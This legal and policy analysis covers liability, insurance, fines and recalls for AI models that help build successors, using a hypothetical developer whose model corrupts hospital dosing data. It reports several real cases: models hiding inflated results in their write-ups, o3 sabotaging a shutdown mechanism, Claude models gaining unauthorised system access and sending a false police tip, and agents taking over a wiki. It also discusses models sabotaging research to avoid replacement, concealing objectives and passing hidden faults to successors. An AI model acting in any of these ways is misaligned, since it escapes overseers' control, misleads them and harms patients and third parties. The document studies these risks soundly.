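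Salib's argument applies only to a system that has lasting goals, recognises that a successor may not share them, and is free to refuse the work. Salib notes that words such as "fear" can be metaphors, as long as the system acts as if it were afraid. Freedom to refuse is the condition least likely to hold in a commercial laboratory, where people decide to build the next model and assign the work. Salib accepts in a footnote that people might improve AI using narrow AI tools that have no awareness of their own situation, and calls this a serious danger. Model 1 might be such a tool.

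A system might also accept some risk that its successor is misaligned. Suppose it could achieve 10 units of its goal alone, while a successor aligned with that goal would achieve 100 and a misaligned one nothing. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance of aligning it is above 10%, so the system wouldn't need to solve alignment completely. If its developer will replace it next month regardless, it can achieve almost nothing alone, and even a 1% chance of a successor that shares its goal is better. The system would then have a reason to help build the successor and pass on its own goals.

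Progress has not levelled off so far, as METR's estimate indicates. This does little to refute Salib, because today's models may lack lasting goals or may not yet be able to build a successor alone.

Even if Salib is right, K's patients are not much safer. He suggests that AI systems opposed to further progress might spoil researchers' data, add bugs to their code or produce misleading results. If Model 1 had done this to delay its own replacement, Model 3 could still have reached the hospital with corrupted dosing data.

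### Published warnings as evidence

In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its public share offering, in which it had to describe the risks to its business, as American companies must. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several of these risks. The company warned that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that if misaligned they could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". It added that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

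Anthropic warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

These warnings would help anyone who sued Anthropic over a faulty successor. A negligence claimant need only show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and American courts usually admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. The warnings would also support a claim of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which requires a foreseeable risk. Warning investors would not excuse the company, because hospital patients harmed by a successor would not have read the share prospectus or agreed to the risk.

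The warnings deserve more weight when they are specific. Nearly a third of the 335-page filing is about risks, but CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a finance professor's observation that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of them. Companies have good reason to do this, because under American securities law investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of the filing, even by honest mistake. A sentence about possible human extinction is therefore weak evidence of how likely the company thinks extinction is. The sentence about faults entering the training of future models is more useful to a claimant, because it describes almost exactly what happened at Company K.

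A company's own safety thresholds can be even better evidence, because the company commits to them in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

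In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In October it told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks Anthropic already has.

This dispute is limited evidence for a claimant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic therefore knew that AI was speeding up its research, but this does not show that it knew a particular successor was dangerous.

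One company's warnings also affect the others' liability, because a court asks what a reasonable developer would have known. K could hardly claim ignorance of a risk that a leading rival had described publicly to investors. In the EU, published research would weaken the defence that nobody could have discovered a defect. After the owl experiments, a developer can't easily argue that faults hidden in training data are an unknown type of danger.

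### Developers that can't constrain a model and developers that don't review it

A developer could also cite evidence that successors are hard to control in its own defense, arguing that no review would have found the fault.

Epoch's test shows why a court shouldn't accept that claim too readily. Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. The write-ups would have misled anyone who relied on them, but Epoch's researchers discovered the problem by checking the work, including the transcripts.

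K's staff relied on this kind of write-up when they approved Model 2. If Model 1's transcripts contained a similar admission about the dosing data, K could have found the fault but chose not to look. Since October 2026, a developer would also find it harder to argue that it was reasonable to trust a model's account of its own research.

The owl experiments are closer to a real inability to detect the problem. A reviewer could read all 10,000 sequences of numbers and find nothing wrong, so K could argue, probably correctly, that more reading would have been pointless. The patients would have to base their claim on another precaution K could have taken, such as starting the successor from an unrelated model or testing its output against known doses.

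Many cases will fall between these two, because a company can nearly always review a little more. IT之家 reports, for example, that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August, and that an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks work the agents have already finished. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human reviewer.

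Suppose a person needs half an hour to read each transcript. Reading 50 a week takes 25 hours, while reading all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, or 1,250 full-time staff. Few courts would demand that. Reading 1,000 would take 500 hours, or about 13 people, which a large developer could easily afford. Whether it should read that many depends on what the extra 950 transcripts would reveal. Stopping at 50 looks careless if reviewers found real problems in most of them, but sensible if problems had already become rare by the thirtieth.

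Developers also choose how fast they work. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in that position can hire more reviewers, slow down or let more code through unread. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. A claimant could quote him as evidence that a slower pace was possible. Anthropic could answer that he was asking for a joint slowdown, and that a company slowing down alone might only lose ground to less careful rivals. Courts have not always accepted what rivals do as an excuse, and they held the owners of the tugs without radios liable.

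A developer can measure what its reviewers miss by planting faults, or by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the automatic system did not flag. If K had done this, it might be able to prove that further review was useless. Without such a check, nobody would know, and ordinary negligence rules require the patients to prove that more review would probably have saved them. K could therefore benefit from never having checked. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would reduce this advantage by letting the patients reach a jury without that proof.

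## Whether damages and fines can still compensate and deter

Proving that K is liable helps the patients only if K can pay. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause is also harder to deter, as the economist Steven Shavell showed with a formal model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In his example, someone who owns $30,000 might cause an accident that does $100,000 of harm. They can lose only $30,000, so they have no more reason to prevent the accident than if it would do $30,000 of harm.

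### When the harm exceeds what the developer owns

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and each year runs a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected loss is

0.1% × $500 billion = $500 million.

The developer can pay at most $20 billion, so it expects to pay only

0.1% × $20 billion = $20 million,

which is 4% of the harm.

A precaution that halved the risk would save society $250 million a year, but it would save a strictly liable developer only $10 million. The developer would therefore not take the precaution if it cost $15 million.

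Under negligence, the same developer might buy the precaution. If courts treated it as part of reasonable care, spending $15 million would free the developer from the whole $20 million rather than half of it. For this reason, Shavell finds that being judgment-proof generally distorts precautions less under negligence than under strict liability. This is a difficulty for supporters of strict liability, who worry most about the largest dangers. But even under negligence, the developer would refuse a precaution that cost $50 million, although it would prevent five times as much expected harm.

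Some developers may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks a company could insure commercially. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, but was less sure about start-ups, whose main assets are their staff and algorithms.

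Some of those start-ups have since become large companies. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company still made an operating loss, and it has promised to spend about $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure by 2045. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts the payments due by the end of next September at $69.8 billion. If a company with such commitments failed, its suppliers would compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

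Anthropic was also reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. On paper, a company worth that much could pay $500 billion by selling new shares. But its value depends on future profits, and the catastrophe that made it liable might also drive away its customers or lead governments to shut down its models. Its owners could then lose almost everything while the victims collected very little. So damages probably deter such a company more strongly than the 4% figure suggests, but they might still compensate its victims as poorly as that figure suggests.

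### How large the fines are

A fine can deter a company without equaling the damage a catastrophe would cause, but it has to exceed what the company saves by breaking the rule.

California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. (The Act's better-known maximum of 7% is for banned uses of AI.)

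The table applies these limits to a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue. For comparison, MarketWatch reports that Anthropic had $34.5 billion of expenses in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of them for computing and infrastructure. Computing and infrastructure therefore cost at least $63 million a day, though that includes running models for customers as well as developing new ones.

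| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time in which Anthropic spends as much on computing and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.003% | 23 minutes at most |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.003% | 23 minutes at most |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.01% | 69 minutes at most |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | $900 million | 3% | About two weeks at most |

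The American fines could add up if a company broke many rules, but California would need to prove 900 violations to match the European maximum.

Suppose K is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full, and its published safety framework promises a full human review of Model 2. If K skips the review, it saves $3 million and risks a fine of $1 million. If the state has a one in five chance of finding out, the expected fine is $200,000. A company that considered only these amounts would skip the review, but it might not if it also worried about its reputation or about giving future claimants evidence of carelessness.

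The European fine is large enough to matter, but it is based on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier. For a company growing that fast, a fine of 3% of last year's turnover is only about 0.2% of this year's.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurance could provide money that a developer doesn't have, but many insurers are withdrawing from AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by April American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available for general liability policies on 1 January, and in July the organisation that drafts these exclusions confirmed that it was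 working on others for AI agents.

Some exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one that would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A hospital with that exclusion in its policy might have no cover for a nurse's mistake if the patient's lawyer also blamed the software. Many policyholders may not know whether they are covered. In *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) warned insurance brokers in November that most of their clients hadn't checked.

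The Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, compared 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, it marked 13 as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. The number of exclusions somewhat exaggerates the gap, because it includes risks that a policy would not be expected to cover, such as patent infringement under an employment policy. Bodily injury caused by defective AI was still insurable under product and general liability policies. K might therefore find cover for the patients' $40 million more easily than for the hospital's $60 million.

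The hospital may not recover much under its contract with K either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. If K used the same clause and the hospital paid $2 million a year, the hospital could recover at most $2 million.

A few specialist insurers do cover AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million, which would be enough for K's patients. Insurers attach conditions to AI cover. Munich Re, for example, agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the system performs worse. Beazley's underwriters ask how a company governs its AI before they offer cover. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

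The largest developers need far more than $50 million in insurance cover. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million by October 2025, although Semafor noted that sources disagreed about the figure. That amount would cover 0.06% of a $500 billion loss. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has told investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

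Both companies have explored setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can make sense for routine claims, but most of its money comes from the parent, so it adds little when the parent can't pay.

### How an insurer would price a successor

An insurer normally starts with past claims. Suppose hospitals have used K's older software for a combined 1,000 years without a serious accident. Using a common statistical rule, the insurer divides three by that number and can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 0.3% per hospital per year. For a possible loss of $40 million, the expected cost is then at most $120,000 per hospital per year.

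That calculation doesn't cover a model K hasn't built yet, which may have new faults. Even for existing systems, past losses don't reliably predict future ones. CSIS lists payouts and claims over false AI output ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed its passenger to more than $100 million.

An insurer would therefore probably cover K for a year without fixing a price for covering the successor. The policy could require K to report each new model before using it, let the insurer test the model, and exclude any harm the model caused until K and the insurer had agreed on a premium. The insurer could also base its price on the development process, charging less if K's reviewers caught most of the faults that testers had planted. For a model like Model 2, which K never sells, the insurer would need access to K's own computers and records.

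Even if an insurer can estimate the accident rate well, it may face many claims at once. Suppose it covers 100 hospitals for $40 million each. If their accidents are independent and the rate is 0.3%, it will rarely face more than two claims in a year, so it needs about $80 million in reserve. If all 100 hospitals use Model 3, one fault could produce 100 claims, so the insurer needs $4 billion. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but if keeping money in reserve costs 8% a year, the reserve costs $64,000 per hospital in the first case and $3.2 million in the second.

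Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the insurance industry can't afford a developer's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses, which helps explain why coverage limits are so low. Automated development could increase this risk by spreading one model's faults to several products.

### Compulsory insurance

Judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover for the developer in the first example would cost at least $500 million a year, and 96% of that would pay for losses the developer would never have borne. A legal requirement to insure would make the developer pay for the whole expected loss, and so take it into account when deciding whether the successor was worth building.

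Compulsory insurance might not make the developer more careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that it tends to improve precautions if insurers can see how careful their customers are, and weakens them if insurers can't. A company with full cover and a fixed premium saves nothing by preventing accidents. Since a developer's own staff may rely on a model's summary of its own work, an insurer will often struggle to judge how careful the developer has been.

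Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage instead of requiring better security, and often reimbursed ransom payments. CSIS replies that insurers lacked reliable ways to inspect their customers, and wants government-licensed verifiers to do this for AI. Those verifiers would have as much material to read as on-site inspectors would.

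Trout prefers a narrow insurance requirement covering only catastrophic risks. He would encourage a few large developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer its customers own), and would not let a developer meet the requirement solely through an insurer it owns. A single insurer could study the developers in depth without losing customers to a less demanding rival. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from such a requirement, though it did not fund the research. Developers cannot buy more cover than the market provides, which Trout estimates could be $20 billion at most, or 4% of the loss in the example.

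The law could require minimum assets instead, but a minimum of $500 billion would exclude nearly every developer, including careful ones that could pay their full expected loss each year. Shavell also discusses extending liability to richer parties who can influence the company, which for AI might mean a cloud provider. Anthropic, for example, has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, and a provider on that scale could demand safety checks before supplying the computing power. Liability would also give providers a reason to charge small developers more or refuse to serve them.

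### Nuclear pools and state backstops

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not provide enough cover for reactors. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now runs until 2065.

The Act provides compensation in two layers. Each power plant site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors, the two layers total about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, cost the insurers only about $71 million, so operators have never had to contribute to the second layer.

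*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for the developers of the most capable AI models. These developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Only the developer would be liable, so victims wouldn't have to work out which of several companies to sue. The limit would make the risk insurable and would be well above what the developer could otherwise pay. A limit can still leave most of the harm uncompensated because, as *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out, it doesn't reduce the damage itself.

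If ten developers each agreed to contribute up to $10 billion after a catastrophe, together they could pay $100 billion, a fifth of the loss in the example. This pool would also give each developer a financial interest in the others' safety. A developer whose nine rivals each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year would expect to pay about $90 million a year for their accidents, so it might press for shared standards and inspections. But a catastrophe caused by one developer might ruin the whole industry and leave the pool unable to pay victims.

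CSIS sees limits to the nuclear comparison. There are few reactors, their locations are known, and one federal agency regulates them. A faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses at once, making it harder to decide which losses belong to a single accident. Collecting contributions is less affected, because few companies develop the most capable models. The comparison fails for a system without an owner, because there would be no one to join a pool.

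A government could cover losses above what the developers can pay. If it did so for nothing, the developer in the example would still expect to pay only $20 million a year. Trout suggests that the state charge a premium based on the risk. Here the right premium for covering everything above the first $20 billion would be

0.1% × $480 billion = $480 million a year.

Together with the $20 million the developer already expects to pay, this equals the full expected loss. The developer would also have a reason to reduce the risk if officials lowered the premium when it did. But officials would have to estimate the same unknown probability as a private insurer, probably under pressure from companies that wanted a lower estimate.

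### Compensation schemes in the EU

Article 8(5) of the EU's Product Liability Directive lets member states compensate victims when no company can be held liable under the directive, or when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. Member states may use an existing compensation scheme or create a new one, preferably without public money.

If K went bankrupt, a country could pay the forty patients from a levy on companies that sell medical software. A levy of $200,000 on each of 200 companies would raise the $40 million. The scheme could also help victims of an ownerless system, which few other legal rules do, but only if a defective product had harmed them. The hospital would get nothing, as with other claims under the directive.

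The article permits such schemes but doesn't require them, so a patient's compensation could depend on the country where the accident happened. A flat levy would do little to deter carelessness, since a careful company would pay as much as a careless one. A country could charge riskier companies more, but it would need the information that insurers lack.

### Whether liability has made other industries safer

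Studies of other industries suggest that liability often changes behaviour, but the size of the effect varies.

The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied traffic deaths in American states from 1970 to 1998, when some states adopted no-fault insurance, which restricts lawsuits between drivers. Comparing states and years, they estimated in 2004 that the reduction in liability had increased deaths by about 6%. They also found that deaths rose when more drivers had insurance, which fits Shavell's warning about insurers that can't observe their customers.

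The effect seems to be larger in workplaces. Employers pay for workers' compensation insurance whether or not they are at fault for an injury, and large firms with more accidents pay higher premiums. Around 1990, the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi used differences in benefits to estimate that deaths at work would have been roughly a fifth to a third higher without workers' compensation.

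The medical evidence is mixed. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied the effects of a rule that bars active-duty American soldiers, but not their families, from suing over negligent treatment in military hospitals. When doctors were immune from suit, spending on inpatients was about 5% lower and patients did no measurably worse. This suggests that liability leads doctors to provide some care that doesn't help patients. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospitals in five states that had capped malpractice damages with hospitals elsewhere, and found that preventable harm to patients increased after the caps.

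Two studies deal with companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980, as firms moved dangerous work into companies with few assets. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a bond or similar security against the cost of cleaning up their wells. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially after the rule took effect. Some production ended, and most of the rest moved to larger firms with better records.

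The Texas study gives some support to compulsory insurance, but officials there knew roughly what it costs to plug an abandoned well. Similar information could build up for products like K's records software, because hospitals notice dosing errors and make claims. These findings apply fairly well to ordinary accidents, although past claims become a less reliable guide to future ones with each new successor.

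Damages and fines are poorly suited to catastrophes. An insurer would need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that a developer's annual risk was below 0.1%. With twelve leading developers, that would take 250 years, and the models would have changed radically long before then.

Until there is a loss history, liability's power to deter a catastrophe depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in an industry with so many young companies. Suppose the true annual chance is 0.1% but the developer believes it is 0.001%. Even if it could pay the full $500 billion, it would expect to pay only $5 million a year, or 1% of the true expected loss. In this example, the developer's optimism weakens deterrence more than its lack of money did.

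## Whether a dangerous successor can be found, recalled or shut down

Damages and insurance cannot stop a faulty model from running. Somebody has to notice the fault, find every model that has it, and repair those models or switch them off. Regulators have supervised this process for cars for decades, and in 2026 a driverless taxi company went through it repeatedly for software faults.

### How a software recall works

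When a carmaker recalls cars with bad brakes, the owners take them to a garage, but a company recalling software usually sends out a corrected version or disables the dangerous function. American law still treats a software fix for a vehicle's safety defect as a recall, because a manufacturer that discovers such a defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and fix it for free.

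Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, issued two recalls on the same day in November 2026. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, and the other was for cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. Each recall appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

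A recall starts when someone detects the fault. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Construction workers can see a taxi driving past their barriers, but a wrong number in a patient's record is much harder to spot, so the first sign of Company K's fault might be an injured patient.

The company then has to work out which software has the fault. Waymo identified its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and it operates every car that uses them. K would also have to check the rest of the family, because if the fault came from Model 2, every other product that Model 2 helped to build could have it too.

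The company has to stop people using the faulty function while it looks for a repair. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The recalls followed within days, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. K could switch off Model 3 just as quickly, but the hospital needs its records to treat patients, so K would need a backup system ready.

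Waymo had already corrected the police-signal fault when it filed the recall. By the end of November it still had no remedy for the closed-lane fault, so its cars stayed off freeways. K might find it hard to replace Model 3, because Model 2 could also have produced K's other records software, with the same fault.

The last step in a recall is to confirm that the repair worked. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*) after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). By October, its cars were entering closed freeway lanes again.

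Eleven incidents in 40 days is about one every four days. If a repair changed nothing and the incidents were independent, Waymo would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 11 days of normal freeway driving without another. It could learn fairly quickly, then, whether a repair had helped at all. To be 95% confident that the repair had cut the rate by nine tenths, it would need about 110 days without an incident. If K's fault affects one record in a million, K would need to check about three million repaired records and find no fault to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

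### The European Commission's recall power

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may first negotiate with the developer, and the Commission can make any resulting promises binding. This could work quickly if the developer cooperates. If the developer refuses a request, the Commission can fine it, but the model may keep running while the two sides dispute the fine.

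Article 93 refers only to "the model", so it is unclear how far a recall would extend to successors. A recall of Model 1 could plausibly cover versions that K had merely retrained, since the Commission's guidelines count them as the same model. But if Model 1 trained Model 2 from scratch, Model 2 is a separate model, and the Commission would probably have to justify acting on it separately. If K never supplied Model 2 to anyone, the Commission also can't sensibly withdraw or recall it, and could at most ask K to reduce the risk, assuming the Act covers Model 2 at all.

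A national regulator is more likely to help K's patients. Under Article 79, it can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system within at most 15 working days. The regulator would only have to show that the hospital's software was dangerous, and could leave K to find out which earlier model caused the fault.

### American recall powers

NHTSA can order a recall if a manufacturer won't start one, but its authority covers only vehicles and their equipment. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order companies to repair, replace or refund dangerous consumer products. Hospital software is not a consumer product, and the law is unsettled on whether a program sold to households without a physical device would be one.

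The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order the recall of a medical device that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, and software can be a medical device. But in 2016 Congress excluded much of the software that only stores, transfers or displays patient records. K could argue that Model 3 does nothing more than that. The FDA would have a stronger case for treating Model 3 as a device if it also analysed the records or recommended doses.

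American regulators can recall some products that contain AI, but none has a general power to recall AI models. A state can ask a court to order a company to stop, as California has done in its suit against OpenAI. The court will need evidence first, and the company may keep using the model in the meantime.

### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies delete models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with any models or algorithms developed even partly with users' biometric information. A 2022 settlement with the weight-loss company WW International imposed a similar requirement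 for children's data.

It is unclear whether such an order would cover a successor. Suppose K had trained Model 1 on patient records it obtained unlawfully, and Model 1 then wrote all the training data for Model 2. The FTC could argue that K had developed Model 2 partly with the patients' records, but K would reply that Model 2's training data contained none of them. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used broader wording, covering models derived wholly or partly from customers' images. But these companies settled, so no court had to decide how many generations of models such wording covers.

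The owl experiments support a broad reading because they suggest that some of what Model 1 learned from the patients could carry over to Model 2, at least if both models started from the same weights.

The FTC has mostly used deletion to stop companies profiting from data they should not have had, but K's patients are complaining about dosing errors. The closest precedent is Rite Aid, where the FTC alleged that facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters and that the company had not taken reasonable care to prevent this. The FTC might bring a similar case against K, but deleting Model 3 immediately would destroy evidence of how the fault arose. A better order would take the model out of use and keep a secure copy for investigators.

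### California's rejected shutdown duty

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and all derivatives that the developer controlled. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

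The bill's shutdown requirement covered only derivatives within the developer's control. This limit mattered to companies that publish their weights, because they can't shut down a stranger's copy. The bill defined derivatives as copies of the original model, including copies that someone had fine-tuned or combined with other software, so a Model 3 that Model 2 trained from scratch would not have been a derivative. K would still have needed to be able to shut Model 3 down if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million.

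Newsom objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. K's records software supports his objection, since a fairly small model could corrupt doses. But a narrow duty can still be useful, and the veto left even the largest models without one. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, contains no equivalent duty.

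### Servers, downloads and ownerless systems

A model that runs only on its developer's servers is the easiest to stop, because the developer can cut off every customer at once and no customer has a copy. Stopping Model 2 inside K takes more work, because K's staff would have to find every agent, testing tool and training run that uses it. They should also be able to cut off Model 2's computing power without its cooperation, because OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in most of Palisade's initial trials.

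Published weights are much harder to recall. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked online, and copies kept circulating after Meta sent takedown requests. A hosting platform can withdraw a model by deleting its own copy, which prevents new downloads from its site, but existing copies keep running.

Suppose people have downloaded 50,000 copies of K's model and delete 95% of them when K asks, leaving 2,500. If the problem is a dosing error, the request has still done a lot of good, because most hospitals would want to stop using a faulty product. But if the model helps people make weapons, those most likely to keep a copy are the people K most needs to stop. No recall power solves this, so a regulator has to consider the danger before the developer publishes the weights.

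If a system has no owner, a regulator would have to order server companies to delete the copies they host. SB 1047 would have helped a little by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models, but only if the customer used enough computing power to train one of the largest models. An ownerless Model 3 managing hospital records would probably use far less computing power than that.

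The result would depend on how quickly hosts found the copies. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, each makes one more every week, and the hosts then delete a share *f* of the total. After *n* weeks the number left is

1,000 × [2(1 − *f*)]ⁿ.

Suppose a system starts with 1,000 copies, and the number would double each week if none were deleted. If hosting companies delete 60% of the copies each week, the last one is probably gone after about 31 weeks. If they delete 40%, there are more than 6,000 copies after ten weeks. A country that persuaded its own hosting companies to cooperate might therefore still fail to shut the system down if the system could rent servers elsewhere.

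### How long developers take to notice

A company can start a recall only after someone notices a problem. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show how long that can take, even at a company that keeps detailed records and searches them with AI.

In July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. It had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some relevant transcripts. The company found them in August while preparing material for the evaluator METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

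Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring, but no reviewer checked the 98% that the scan passed over.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed less serious actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on an outside server, obtained restricted data and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

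On 18 July, during an automated test on randomly chosen web pages, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to most accounts in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), though Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

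Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip and another nine to report it, on 7 October. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened only those nine days, because such deadlines usually start when the company learns of an incident. To shorten the other 72, a law would have to require better monitoring.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked every case in the report in its own tests. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the tests do not show how well the tools would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

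Outside testers can find problems too. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with some safeguards off, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings in August without relying on the developer to disclose anything. OpenAI, by contrast, seems to have known for months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki before it told the public, according to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026).

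### The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have led to the first test of the EU's new enforcement powers. In October the Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concern OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered.

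By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it was still assessing the replies but could begin formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

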